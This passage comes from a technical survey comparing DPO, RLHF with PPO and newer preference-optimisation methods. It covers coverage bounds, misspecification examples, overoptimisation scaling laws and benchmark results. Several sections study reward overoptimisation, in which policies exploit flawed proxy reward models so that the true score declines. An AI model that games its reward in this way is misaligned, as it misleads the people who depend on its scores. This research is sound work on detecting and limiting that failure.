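To test these methods, they relabelled comparisons of summaries using a reward model that served as the truth, then chose 30,000 pairs so that the longer summary won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. They report that distillation, especially the pessimistic kind, clearly beat DPO and IPO when the data were biased by length and roughly matched them when the data were unbiased.

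### When responses are missing from the data

The distillation theorem assumes that any pair of responses might appear in the data. A fixed set of preference pairs leaves out almost all possible responses, and DPO's loss has no term for the missing ones. RLHF estimates its KL penalty from the policy's own responses. If the policy starts to favour an unusual response, that response turns up in the samples and the penalty rises.

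Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) made this contrast precise in *The Importance of Online Data*. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes their counterexample as an implicit reward that is close to the true reward even though the corresponding policy is far from the reference.

The running example shows how this can happen. Add a response D with reward 0, which the reference gives with probability one in a million. Consider a policy that gives D 90% of the time and otherwise follows the Gibbs policy for β = 1. Its implicit rewards for A, B and C have the right gaps between them, but D's is 16.8 too high relative to theirs. Only two in a million pairs drawn from the reference include D, so the mean squared error in the reward gaps is 0.0006. Yet the policy's divergence from the reference is 12.1 nats. A dataset of 10,000 pairs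 has a 2% chance of containing D, and if D is absent, this policy and the Gibbs policy have the same DPO loss.

Unlike DPO, RLHF limits how far the policy can diverge from the reference in this case. The optimal policy must score at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, so if the reward model's scores lie between 0 and R, the divergence cannot exceed R/β, whatever mistakes the reward model makes. With scores between 0 and 2 and β = 1, the limit is 2 nats. This limit depends on the bounded scores as much as on the penalty, so if a reward model also overrated D by 16.8, exact RLHF would produce the same bad policy.

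Gopalan and colleagues object that nobody has shown DPO training would reach the implicit reward in Song's counterexample. The loss allows that reward, but it also allows many better policies, so the outcome depends on the network and the optimiser, which the counterexample doesn't model.

### A penalty that tracks coverage

A KL penalty limits how far RLHF can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how unreliable the reward model has become. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a different divergence does. Their measure of coverage is

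C(π) = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from π,

which equals 1 for the reference itself and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference rarely gives. The chi-squared divergence, as they define it, is (C(π) − 1)/2.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the reward model's average error on the policy's responses by e√C(π), where e is its root-mean-square error on the reference's responses. In the running example, the coefficient C(π) is 1.78 for the Gibbs policy at β = 1 and 10 for a policy that always answers C. If e is 0.1, the average error is therefore at most 0.13 for the Gibbs policy and 0.32 for the policy that always answers C. For the policy that gives D 90% of the time, the coefficient is about 810,000, and the same e gives a bound of 90. That policy's KL divergence is 12.1 nats, which gives little indication of how large the error could be.

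Huang and colleagues use a penalty of β times the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The KL part is there for a technical reason. With the chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses exactly zero probability, and the reward can't then be recovered from the policy. With both, the reward is

r(x,y) = β [z + log z] + a constant for each prompt, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

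DPO has log z where this formula has z + log z. Substituting it into the DPO loss gives chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which also clips the margin to limit the effect of very large ratios.

For small ratios, the log z term dominates and the method behaves like DPO. For large ratios, the z term dominates, and raising a response's probability further requires a much larger reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimum multiplies a response's probability by at most 1 + R/β, whereas the Gibbs policy can multiply it by up to exp(R/β). With R = 2 and β = 0.1, these limits are 21 and 485 million. In the running example at β = 1, the new optimum is (0.446, 0.370, 0.184), with a mean reward of 0.74, compared with 1.06 for the Gibbs policy.

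In return for this caution, χPO has a guarantee that holds against every comparison policy π. With n labelled pairs drawn from the reference, and β tuned for that policy, the mean true reward falls short of π's by no more than about

V e^(2R) √(C(π) log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and V bounds the gaps between implicit rewards. What matters is how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match. For DPO, the corresponding bounds depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. Earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite found the same for RLHF with PPO, in the case of linear policies, so poor coverage isn't a weakness of DPO alone.

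The guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a policy class that contains the new optimum. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee of this kind when preferences don't follow a single reward. The ideal β is also hard to find because it depends on the unknown true reward. A β chosen without knowing that reward still gives a guarantee, but with C(π) instead of √C(π) in the bound.

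The number of pairs needed also grows with e^(4R). That factor is about 3,000 when rewards range from 0 to 2, and more than 10¹⁷ when they range from 0 to 10. A method that penalises rare responses will also be slow to adopt rare responses that are good. By this bound, matching a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response takes 100,000 times as many pairs as matching one that always answers C.

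Fisch and colleagues add KL(π_ref || π) to the DPO loss. Apart from a constant, this term is a supervised loss on the reference model's own responses. Huang and colleagues prove that the combination does not achieve their guarantee in general. The combination needs a convex policy class, one that contains every mixture of its members, and neural networks don't form such a class.

### When the network cannot express the optimum

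DPO and RLHF can disagree even with unlimited data and exact optimisation if the policy class is too restricted. Gopalan and colleagues start from the average DPO loss when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. For each pair of responses, this loss is a constant plus the KL divergence from the true choice probability to the probability the policy implies. DPO therefore finds the implicit reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights don't matter if some policy in the class matches every true probability, but otherwise they determine which errors the policy makes.

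Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter θ:

π_θ = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1)/(e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1).

The reference policy is uniform (θ = 0) and has a mean reward of 2.00. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, so the best response can become more likely than under the reference only if θ is negative.

Now suppose that the data compare only responses 1 and 3, and that β = 1. The true reward gap is 2 − 1 = 1. The gap between the implicit rewards is log(e^θ/1) = θ, because the uniform reference cancels. DPO can match the data exactly by setting θ = 1. The policy becomes (0.665, 0.090, 0.245), and its mean reward is

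2 × 0.665 + 3 × 0.090 + 1 × 0.245 = 1.85.

DPO has correctly fitted the preference for response 1 over response 3, but because one parameter sets all the probabilities, this has made the best response the least likely. RLHF with the true reward and the same policy class would give θ ≈ −1.0 and a mean reward of 2.42. The penalised objective depends on all three rewards, and the policy that maximises it can't have a lower mean reward than the reference.

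In simulations, Gopalan and colleagues include all three comparisons but vary how often they appear. They subtract 1 from every reward, which does not change any preference, and the table adds the 1 back.

| Number of comparisons (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | Method | θ | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 1.97 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 2.20 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 2.17 |
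| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | 2.03 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 2.20 |

If the 1–2 and 2–3 comparisons are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once the 1–3 comparison is more than about 3.6 times as common as either. DPO improves the policy if the pairs are sampled from the reference, which gives each response a probability of one third and so produces the three comparisons equally often. Gopalan and colleagues conclude from the example that good coverage by the reference isn't enough, but the failure needs both a restricted network and a dataset whose pairs are distributed quite differently from the reference's responses. Public preference datasets may well meet the second condition, since their responses often come from other models.

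AuxDPO, their remedy, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response during training. The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. Left unrestricted, they could explain all the preferences and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets δ for which

average of δ(x,y) ∇ log π_ref(y|x) over the reference's responses = 0.

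Adding such an offset to the reward does not change the gradient of the mean reward at the reference model, so the offset would not affect RLHF, at least for small steps.

In the example, the condition forces responses 1 and 2 to have the same offset, while response 3 has its own. The offsets can account for any gap between response 3 and the other two, but they cannot change the gap between responses 1 and 2. θ alone must fit that gap, so 2θ = 2 − 3 and θ = −0.5. Both sets of comparison counts give this answer, as the table shows. If the data compared only responses 1 and 3, however, the offsets could fit the data at any θ, and AuxDPO would not favour the right value.

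The proof that AuxDPO recovers the RLHF solution holds for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference. At β = 1 the approximation is already rough, since AuxDPO reaches −0.5 while the exact optimum is about −1.0.

For language models, AuxDPO uses two offsets per preference pair and replaces the exact condition with a penalty computed on each batch. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. The model answered 25.4% correctly before this training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap was smaller, with 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. They also report that AuxDPO's advantage was large when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as one would expect if limited expressiveness were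 the problem. But the offsets also reduce the pressure to fit every label, which could help for reasons unrelated to the theory. In their implementation, AuxDPO reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs.

### When the reference ranks responses wrongly

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the more sweeping claim that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives only if, for every pair in the data, the Gibbs policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. This condition can fail because the Gibbs policy starts from the reference's odds. If the reference's log-odds in favour of the worse response exceed the reward gap divided by β, the Gibbs policy favours that response too.

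The running example violates their condition. At β = 1, the Gibbs policy assigns 37.9% probability to B and 34.3% to C, although 73% of raters prefer C, because the reference produces B three times as often as C. Yet the Gibbs policy still minimises the average DPO loss on comparisons of B with C. The loss depends on the policy's odds relative to the reference's, so it can reach its minimum whichever response the policy ranks higher. With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels and an unrestricted policy, the Gibbs policy always minimises the DPO loss, so the theorem as stated is wrong.

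The gap is in the second half of the appendix proof. Yang and colleagues start from the Gibbs policy, slightly raise the odds of the preferred response, and calculate that the loss falls, but they include only comparisons that the preferred response wins. In the example, raising the margin from 1 to 1.2 lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.263 when C wins, but raises it from 1.313 to 1.463 when B wins. C wins 73% of the time, so the average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.586.

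The calculation also never uses the condition on the reference. If it were right for Bradley–Terry labels, the Gibbs policy would never be optimal for DPO, even when the condition holds. But according to the first half of the proof, the Gibbs policy is optimal in that case, and this requires labels in both directions. According to a clarification in the appendix, the algebra of DPO's derivation does work whichever response the Gibbs policy ranks higher, but the claim holds because the loss always falls as the policy favours the preferred response more. This is true of one-sided labels, for which DPO has no finite optimum however good the reference is.

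Some of the argument holds without the theorem. A policy can lower the DPO loss and improve on the reference in every comparison while still giving the worse response more often than the better one. Exact RLHF would allow the same outcome, since the cause is the penalty for departing from a flawed reference. With one-sided labels, the gradient also weakens as training proceeds. If the reference's log-odds against the preferred response are 47 and β = 0.1, the gradient weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.009 by the time the policy makes the two responses equally likely. Training could well stop before then, although the gradient never reaches zero.

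Yang and colleagues estimate that their condition fails for 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset when the reference is Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1. The reference's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7, whereas the reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20. Longer responses have lower total probability, so much of that spread may reflect length. Multiplying 0.20 by β gives an average reward gap of 0.02, at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the better response wins 50.5% of the time. The rewards therefore seem to be on a different scale from the one the theory requires, which makes the 45.5% hard to interpret.

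Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective, equal to γ times the average log-odds of preferred over rejected responses. The resulting loss is DPO's with a margin subtracted inside the logistic function:

γ [1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)].

They prove that the optimum ranks every preferred response above its rival if γ is large enough. In the running example at β = 1, their formula shows that γ = 0.0074 is enough to bring C level with B. This guarantee again assumes that each pair has a fixed winner. If B wins 27% of its comparisons with C, the loss applies the margin in B's favour in those cases, so the fitted reward gap rises only from 1 to 1.05 and C stays behind.

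The formula is also hard to apply to real text. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so even a small γ produces an enormous margin. The experiments used γ = 0.25, presumably with rescaled probabilities. A stricter variant requires a minimum margin for every pair and avoids dividing by probabilities, but Yang and colleagues have not tested it.

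With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday requests, the length-adjusted win rates were 26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO.

The difference grew when Yang and colleagues damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses in 20% to 40% of the data. Adjusted win rates were then 15% to 17% for DPO and 24% to 28% for CPO. A margin evidently helps when the reference is poor. But the exact RLHF optimum also inherits a poor reference's odds, and these experiments did not include RLHF, so they cannot show that DPO departs from RLHF.

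## Experiments in which the true reward is known

With human preference data, nobody can compute the true reward of a new response, so a poor result may be due to the optimiser, the reward model or the raters. Some researchers therefore replace the raters with a program, such as a sentiment classifier, a large reward model or an answer checker, and define its score as the true reward. They can then measure both the true reward of the trained policy's responses and its KL divergence from the reference model, and compare the policy with the theoretical reward-KL frontier.

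This design tests how well a method reaches a known target, but it can't show that the target is what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this the main limitation of their experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and add that one reward model may resemble another more than it resembles a person. If the reward model that stands in for people and the learned reward miss the same flaws, the experiment will understate the harm from optimising the learned reward.

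### The sentiment frontier

In the 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. They fine-tuned the model on ordinary reviews to get the reference policy. They used a pre-trained sentiment classifier as the true reward, and labelled pairs of continuations by always marking the one with the more positive score as preferred.

The experiment included 22 training runs. DPO used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO used target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. The other runs covered simpler methods, such as imitating the preferred continuations. Every 100 steps, each policy's mean true reward and KL divergence from the reference were measured on test prompts. DPO achieved the highest reward at every divergence. It even beat PPO trained on the classifier's score instead of a learned reward, both in an off-the-shelf implementation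 and in one with normalised rewards and extra tuning.

In that last result, DPO's advantage must come from better optimisation, not a better objective. PPO was optimising the true reward, which is the quantity on the vertical axis, and it was training the same network, so every policy that DPO found was also available to PPO. Wherever DPO's frontier lies above PPO's, PPO failed to find the best policy at that divergence. The experiment used only one small model and one team's PPO settings, and better tuning might have closed the gap.

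DPO's training target also did not quite match the true reward. If the reward is the classifier's probability of a positive review, two rewards differ by at most 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model the better continuation should win at most 73% of the time, but in these labels it always won. With unanimous labels, DPO has no finite optimum, so its good frontier must be partly due to when training stopped and how the network generalised across pairs.

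*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) provides later evidence on PPO's tuning. It compares PPO with another reinforcement-learning algorithm for the penalised objective, using default settings that earlier work had optimised for PPO. On summarisation and dialogue, the two algorithms produced very similar curves of reward against KL as the penalty weight varied. Unlike the sentiment test, the comparison used a learned reward model and did not include DPO. Still, similar curves would be expected if both algorithms came close to the best that their shared objective allows.

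### Overoptimisation curves for reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a policy is optimised against only an imperfect copy of the true reward. Their true, or "gold", reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

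They optimised with PPO, using no KL penalty in most runs, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, they calculated the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model scored it −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, however. Among 30,000, the answer with the highest proxy score was about potholes, and it beat the sponge on both scores.

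Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the curves were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d).

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is 10 nats. This supports the formula more strongly than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

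The second curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and its height there is bd. With made-up values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the peak is at 20 nats, with a height of 0.90. If b falls to 0.18, the peak moves to 35 nats and rises to 1.07. In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxies grew larger, while a barely changed, so a policy could move further from its starting point before quality declined.

More data also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training for four passes over the same comparisons had no effect on the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score. The gold scores of the two policies peaked at almost the same KL.

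In these curves, the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL. The Gibbs formula implies this growth close to the reference, and at any distance if rewards are normally distributed under the reference with standard deviation σ. In the normal case, the Gibbs policy raises the mean reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is exactly σ√(2 KL). Roughly normal scores would explain why the pattern lasts so long, although PPO without a penalty doesn't aim at a Gibbs policy.

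The fall in the gold score rules out independent, normally distributed noise, the mildest kind of reward error, because the gold score would have kept rising under such noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to proxies that fail on text unlike their training data. Such failures could make the covariance between true quality and reward negative, which is necessary for the gold score to decline along the path of Gibbs policies.

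The fitted formula for reinforcement learning conflicts with the theory near d = 0. The formula's slope is infinite there, but in theory no policy can gain more than σ√2 per unit of d for small departures. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably fails there, but kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting reward, and PPO evidently makes many of them, which is consistent with its poor frontier in the sentiment experiment. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL cannot be used to compare how hard different methods have optimised. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods gave much more similar curves, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

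A newer study, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It asks how the amount of preference data and the divergence budget work together. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Increasing the divergence K stops helping once K reaches about log M, up to a constant, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling this limit requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. The fits explain 97% to 99% of the variance. The law agrees with the square-root growth in the earlier experiments, but then describes a plateau where Gao and colleagues found a decline. The two results may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues reported that the decline starts at a higher divergence with larger proxies, and the newer proxies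 are much larger than most of theirs.

### What a KL penalty does to the true reward

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A heavier penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, as expected in theory, because the Gibbs policy has the highest possible reward for its divergence. The gold score at a given KL did not change. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so for the gold score it worked like stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on PPO's settings.

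No proof contradicts this finding. The frontier theorem concerns the reward in the objective, which here was the proxy, and does not constrain the gold score. But the finding conflicts with Lambert's claim that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL. In these runs, the gap between proxy and gold scores at a given KL grew with a higher penalty, because the proxy score rose and the gold score did not change.

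*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty may have acted only as early stopping, since an unpenalised run can continue well past the point where the true reward peaks. Only a comparison at equal KL would show whether the penalty has a further benefit. The paper also finds the penalty unnecessary once the reward model has been fine-tuned to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses.

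Resetting the reference during training seems to help more than lowering the penalty's weight. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two procedures. One resets the reference to the current policy after each round and holds β constant. The other keeps the original reference and uses β/i in round i. By the earlier result on repeated updates, both have the same target in every round if each earlier round converges. In practice, lowering β worked better than keeping both β and the reference fixed, but not as well as resetting the reference. The suggested reason is that a reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has so far been reliable.

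With a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model and 1,500 training steps in total, more steps between resets also gave a better gold score for a given KL. So the route a policy takes during training can affect its true reward at a given divergence, even though the early-stopping result held when only the penalty's weight varied. This is consistent with the equivalence proof, because the proof assumes exact convergence and real training rounds stop before converging.

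### The same decline in DPO-type methods

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so it was unclear whether it would overoptimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss on a pair is max(0, 1 − u), where u is the margin, so a pair stops contributing once its margin reaches 1. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven values of β for each method.

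The true reward isn't strictly known here, so the models' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was used instead of a gold score. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out posts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A fall in the win rate could also mean that GPT-4's preferences differ from those of the people who labelled the training pairs.

With all three methods, the win rate first rose and then declined as β fell and the KL grew. At small β, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL at the same β and its win rate began to decline almost at once, whereas the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

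IPO's more restrained behaviour is consistent with the proofs, since its loss pulls margins back towards 1, while DPO's loss keeps falling as margins grow. But SLiC's loss also stops pushing margins up once they reach 1, and SLiC still behaved much like DPO, so unlimited margins cannot be the only cause of DPO's behaviour.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fits equally well. The data show that win rates rise and then fall as KL increases, but they don't favour either formula.

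The implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses was almost unrelated to the win rate. Among models of the same size, neither that accuracy nor the training loss had a clear relationship with quality. This is a problem for anyone who monitors DPO by its loss, but it is consistent with the theory, because the loss is computed only on responses in the data.

Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem to see where training moves probability. A small network makes three choices in a row, with three options each time, giving 27 possible paths, few enough to compute the probability of each. They trained the network to imitate three example paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto paths outside the data at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, though the DPO runs were noisy. Gopalan and colleagues had objected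 that nobody had shown DPO training would reach the bad policies its loss permits. The toy problem shows that training can move towards such policies, at least with extremely little data.

### Variety when a program checks the answer

A checker gives the true reward rather than a proxy, so any loss of variety must come from the objective or from training. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) wrote checkers that determine whether an answer is correct and which of several distinct solutions it represents. They measure variety as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. This probability is 0 if all correct answers represent the same solution and 1 − 1/m if they are spread evenly over m solutions.

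One study trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty's weight, β, was 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The study compared this with a method that stores one correct example of each solution found and keeps training on all of them equally. In the PantryPlan task, the model picks ingredients that meet nutritional limits. In MathIR, it solves algebra problems, and different sequences of steps count as different solutions. The table gives pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct.

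| Task | Training | Variety | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | Ordinary | 0.00 | 53% |
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.93 | 83% |
| PantryPlan | Stored solutions | 0.56 | 80% |
| MathIR | Ordinary | 0.00 | 46% |
| MathIR | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.10 | 21% |
| MathIR | Stored solutions | 0.04 | 82% |

The pass rates for ordinary training average only two runs each and come from a separate comparison, so small differences mean little. The contrast between the tasks is still large. On PantryPlan, the strong penalty kept nearly all the variety, and the pass rate was higher than in ordinary training. On MathIR, it kept little variety, and the pass rate was less than half that of ordinary training.

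The Gibbs formula accounts for much of this. With a pass/fail reward, the optimal policy keeps correct answers in the same relative proportions as in the reference model, and the starting model's variety on PantryPlan was already 0.91. At β = 0.3, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 28. This would raise a 1% success rate on a problem to 22%, giving a pass@8 of 86%, but a 0.1% success rate to only 2.7%, giving a pass@8 of 20%. MathIR's 21% is therefore about what an exact optimiser would achieve from a starting model that almost never succeeds, if the penalty applies to whole responses as in the formula.

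The results at smaller β do not fit the same formula, which predicts equal variety at every positive β. Averaged over the three tasks where the starting model's variety was measurable, variety rose with β while pass@8 fell. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to training dynamics. A solution that happens to appear more often in the samples receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still, while a rare one drops out of the samples and stops being reinforced. At least for pass/fail rewards, this supports Nicolicioiu and colleagues' view that optimisation, rather than a target that lacks variety, causes the loss of diversity.

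A larger β helps, perhaps because it adds more to the penalised reward of correct solutions that have become rarer than under the reference. When a correct solution becomes ten times rarer, its penalised reward rises by β log 10. At β = 0.3 the rise is 0.69, which is large compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer. At β = 0.001 it is 0.0023, which the randomness of a few sampled answers can easily outweigh.

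## Training comparisons on human preference data

When people supply the preferences, nobody can compute the true reward of a new response, so researchers report benchmark scores or a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline. A difference between DPO and PPO on these measures may have causes other than the algorithms. The judge is usually a language model and may favour long answers, and teams may differ in how well they tune PPO. DPO's results also depend on which model wrote the responses in its dataset, and PPO's results depend on the quality of its reward model.

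### The original claim

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used people's comparisons of summaries from a similar model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature. On news articles, which neither method had used in training, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, which DPO cannot use, and they had barely tuned β for DPO.

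People who compared the two models' Reddit summaries preferred DPO's 58% of the time, with a standard error of about 3 points from 272 responses. Changing GPT-4's prompt reversed its overall preference. It preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when it asked just for the summary that better covered the important points. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 tends to prefer longer and more repetitive text. In another comparison, people preferred the original fine-tuned model to PPO 43% of the time, while GPT-4 with the concise prompt preferred it 32% of the time. This 11-point difference between judges is larger than the 4-point gap in win rates.

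For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO matched or beat this substitute. The public model's poor performance probably reflects how it was trained more than any limit of PPO.

### PPO with better tuning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that poor implementations had held PPO back. They changed a standard version by normalising the advantages, using much larger batches, and updating the reference model as a slow moving average of the policy. The changes mattered most for programming. On introductory problems from the APPS dataset, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% within five attempts before reinforcement learning. Standard PPO reduced this to 18.0%,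 while the improved version raised it to 44.4%.

Tuning PPO mattered much less on dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses, and scored the results with a reward model they had not used in training. Standard PPO scored 0.706, the improved version 0.718 and DPO 0.611. When GPT-4 compared PPO's responses with DPO's, PPO won 42% and DPO 30%, with the rest tied.

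A reference that follows the policy lowers the effective temperature, so the best PPO runs, which used a moving reference, were not solving the same penalised problem as DPO. In dialogue, however, the moving reference added only 0.002 to the score, so it cannot explain PPO's lead there.

Xu and colleagues also tested iterative DPO. In each round, the current model writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs with the latest model as the reference. The dialogue score rose to 0.678, which closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to PPO.

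They then trained on SafeRLHF, a set of about 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The preferred response was the more helpful one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They measured the results with separate evaluation models and reported helpfulness relative to Beaver, a published model.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
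| General fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO did badly when its reference model had never trained on text like the responses in the dataset, and improved when extra fine-tuning brought the model closer to those responses. PPO reached a high safety rate with or without the extra fine-tuning. Training DPO on fresh samples made it as safe as PPO, but much less helpful.

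The gap was widest on CodeContests, a set of harder programming problems. The model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, up from 15.2% for the fine-tuned model, while the model trained with iterative DPO solved 3.2%. The model trained with DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs solved none and often wrote meaningless code. Test cases determined which programs were correct, so unreliable human labels could not have caused this failure.

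### The same data and eleven benchmarks

The difference was smaller in later comparisons. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from Tülu 2 13B, an open fine-tuned model, and gave both methods the same labelled pairs from each of five datasets, with at most 60,908 pairs per dataset. They averaged the results over eleven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model averaged 56.8.

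| Dataset | Source | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Web | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Human | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Synthetic | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset where the two were compared, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. Choosing a better dataset could raise scores far more than switching algorithms, since DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

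PPO's lead over DPO also varied by skill. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Almost all of the safety gain comes from Chatbot Arena, where DPO reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO to 79.4. Much of the reasoning gain comes from Nectar. Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematical problems, which may explain part of that gain.

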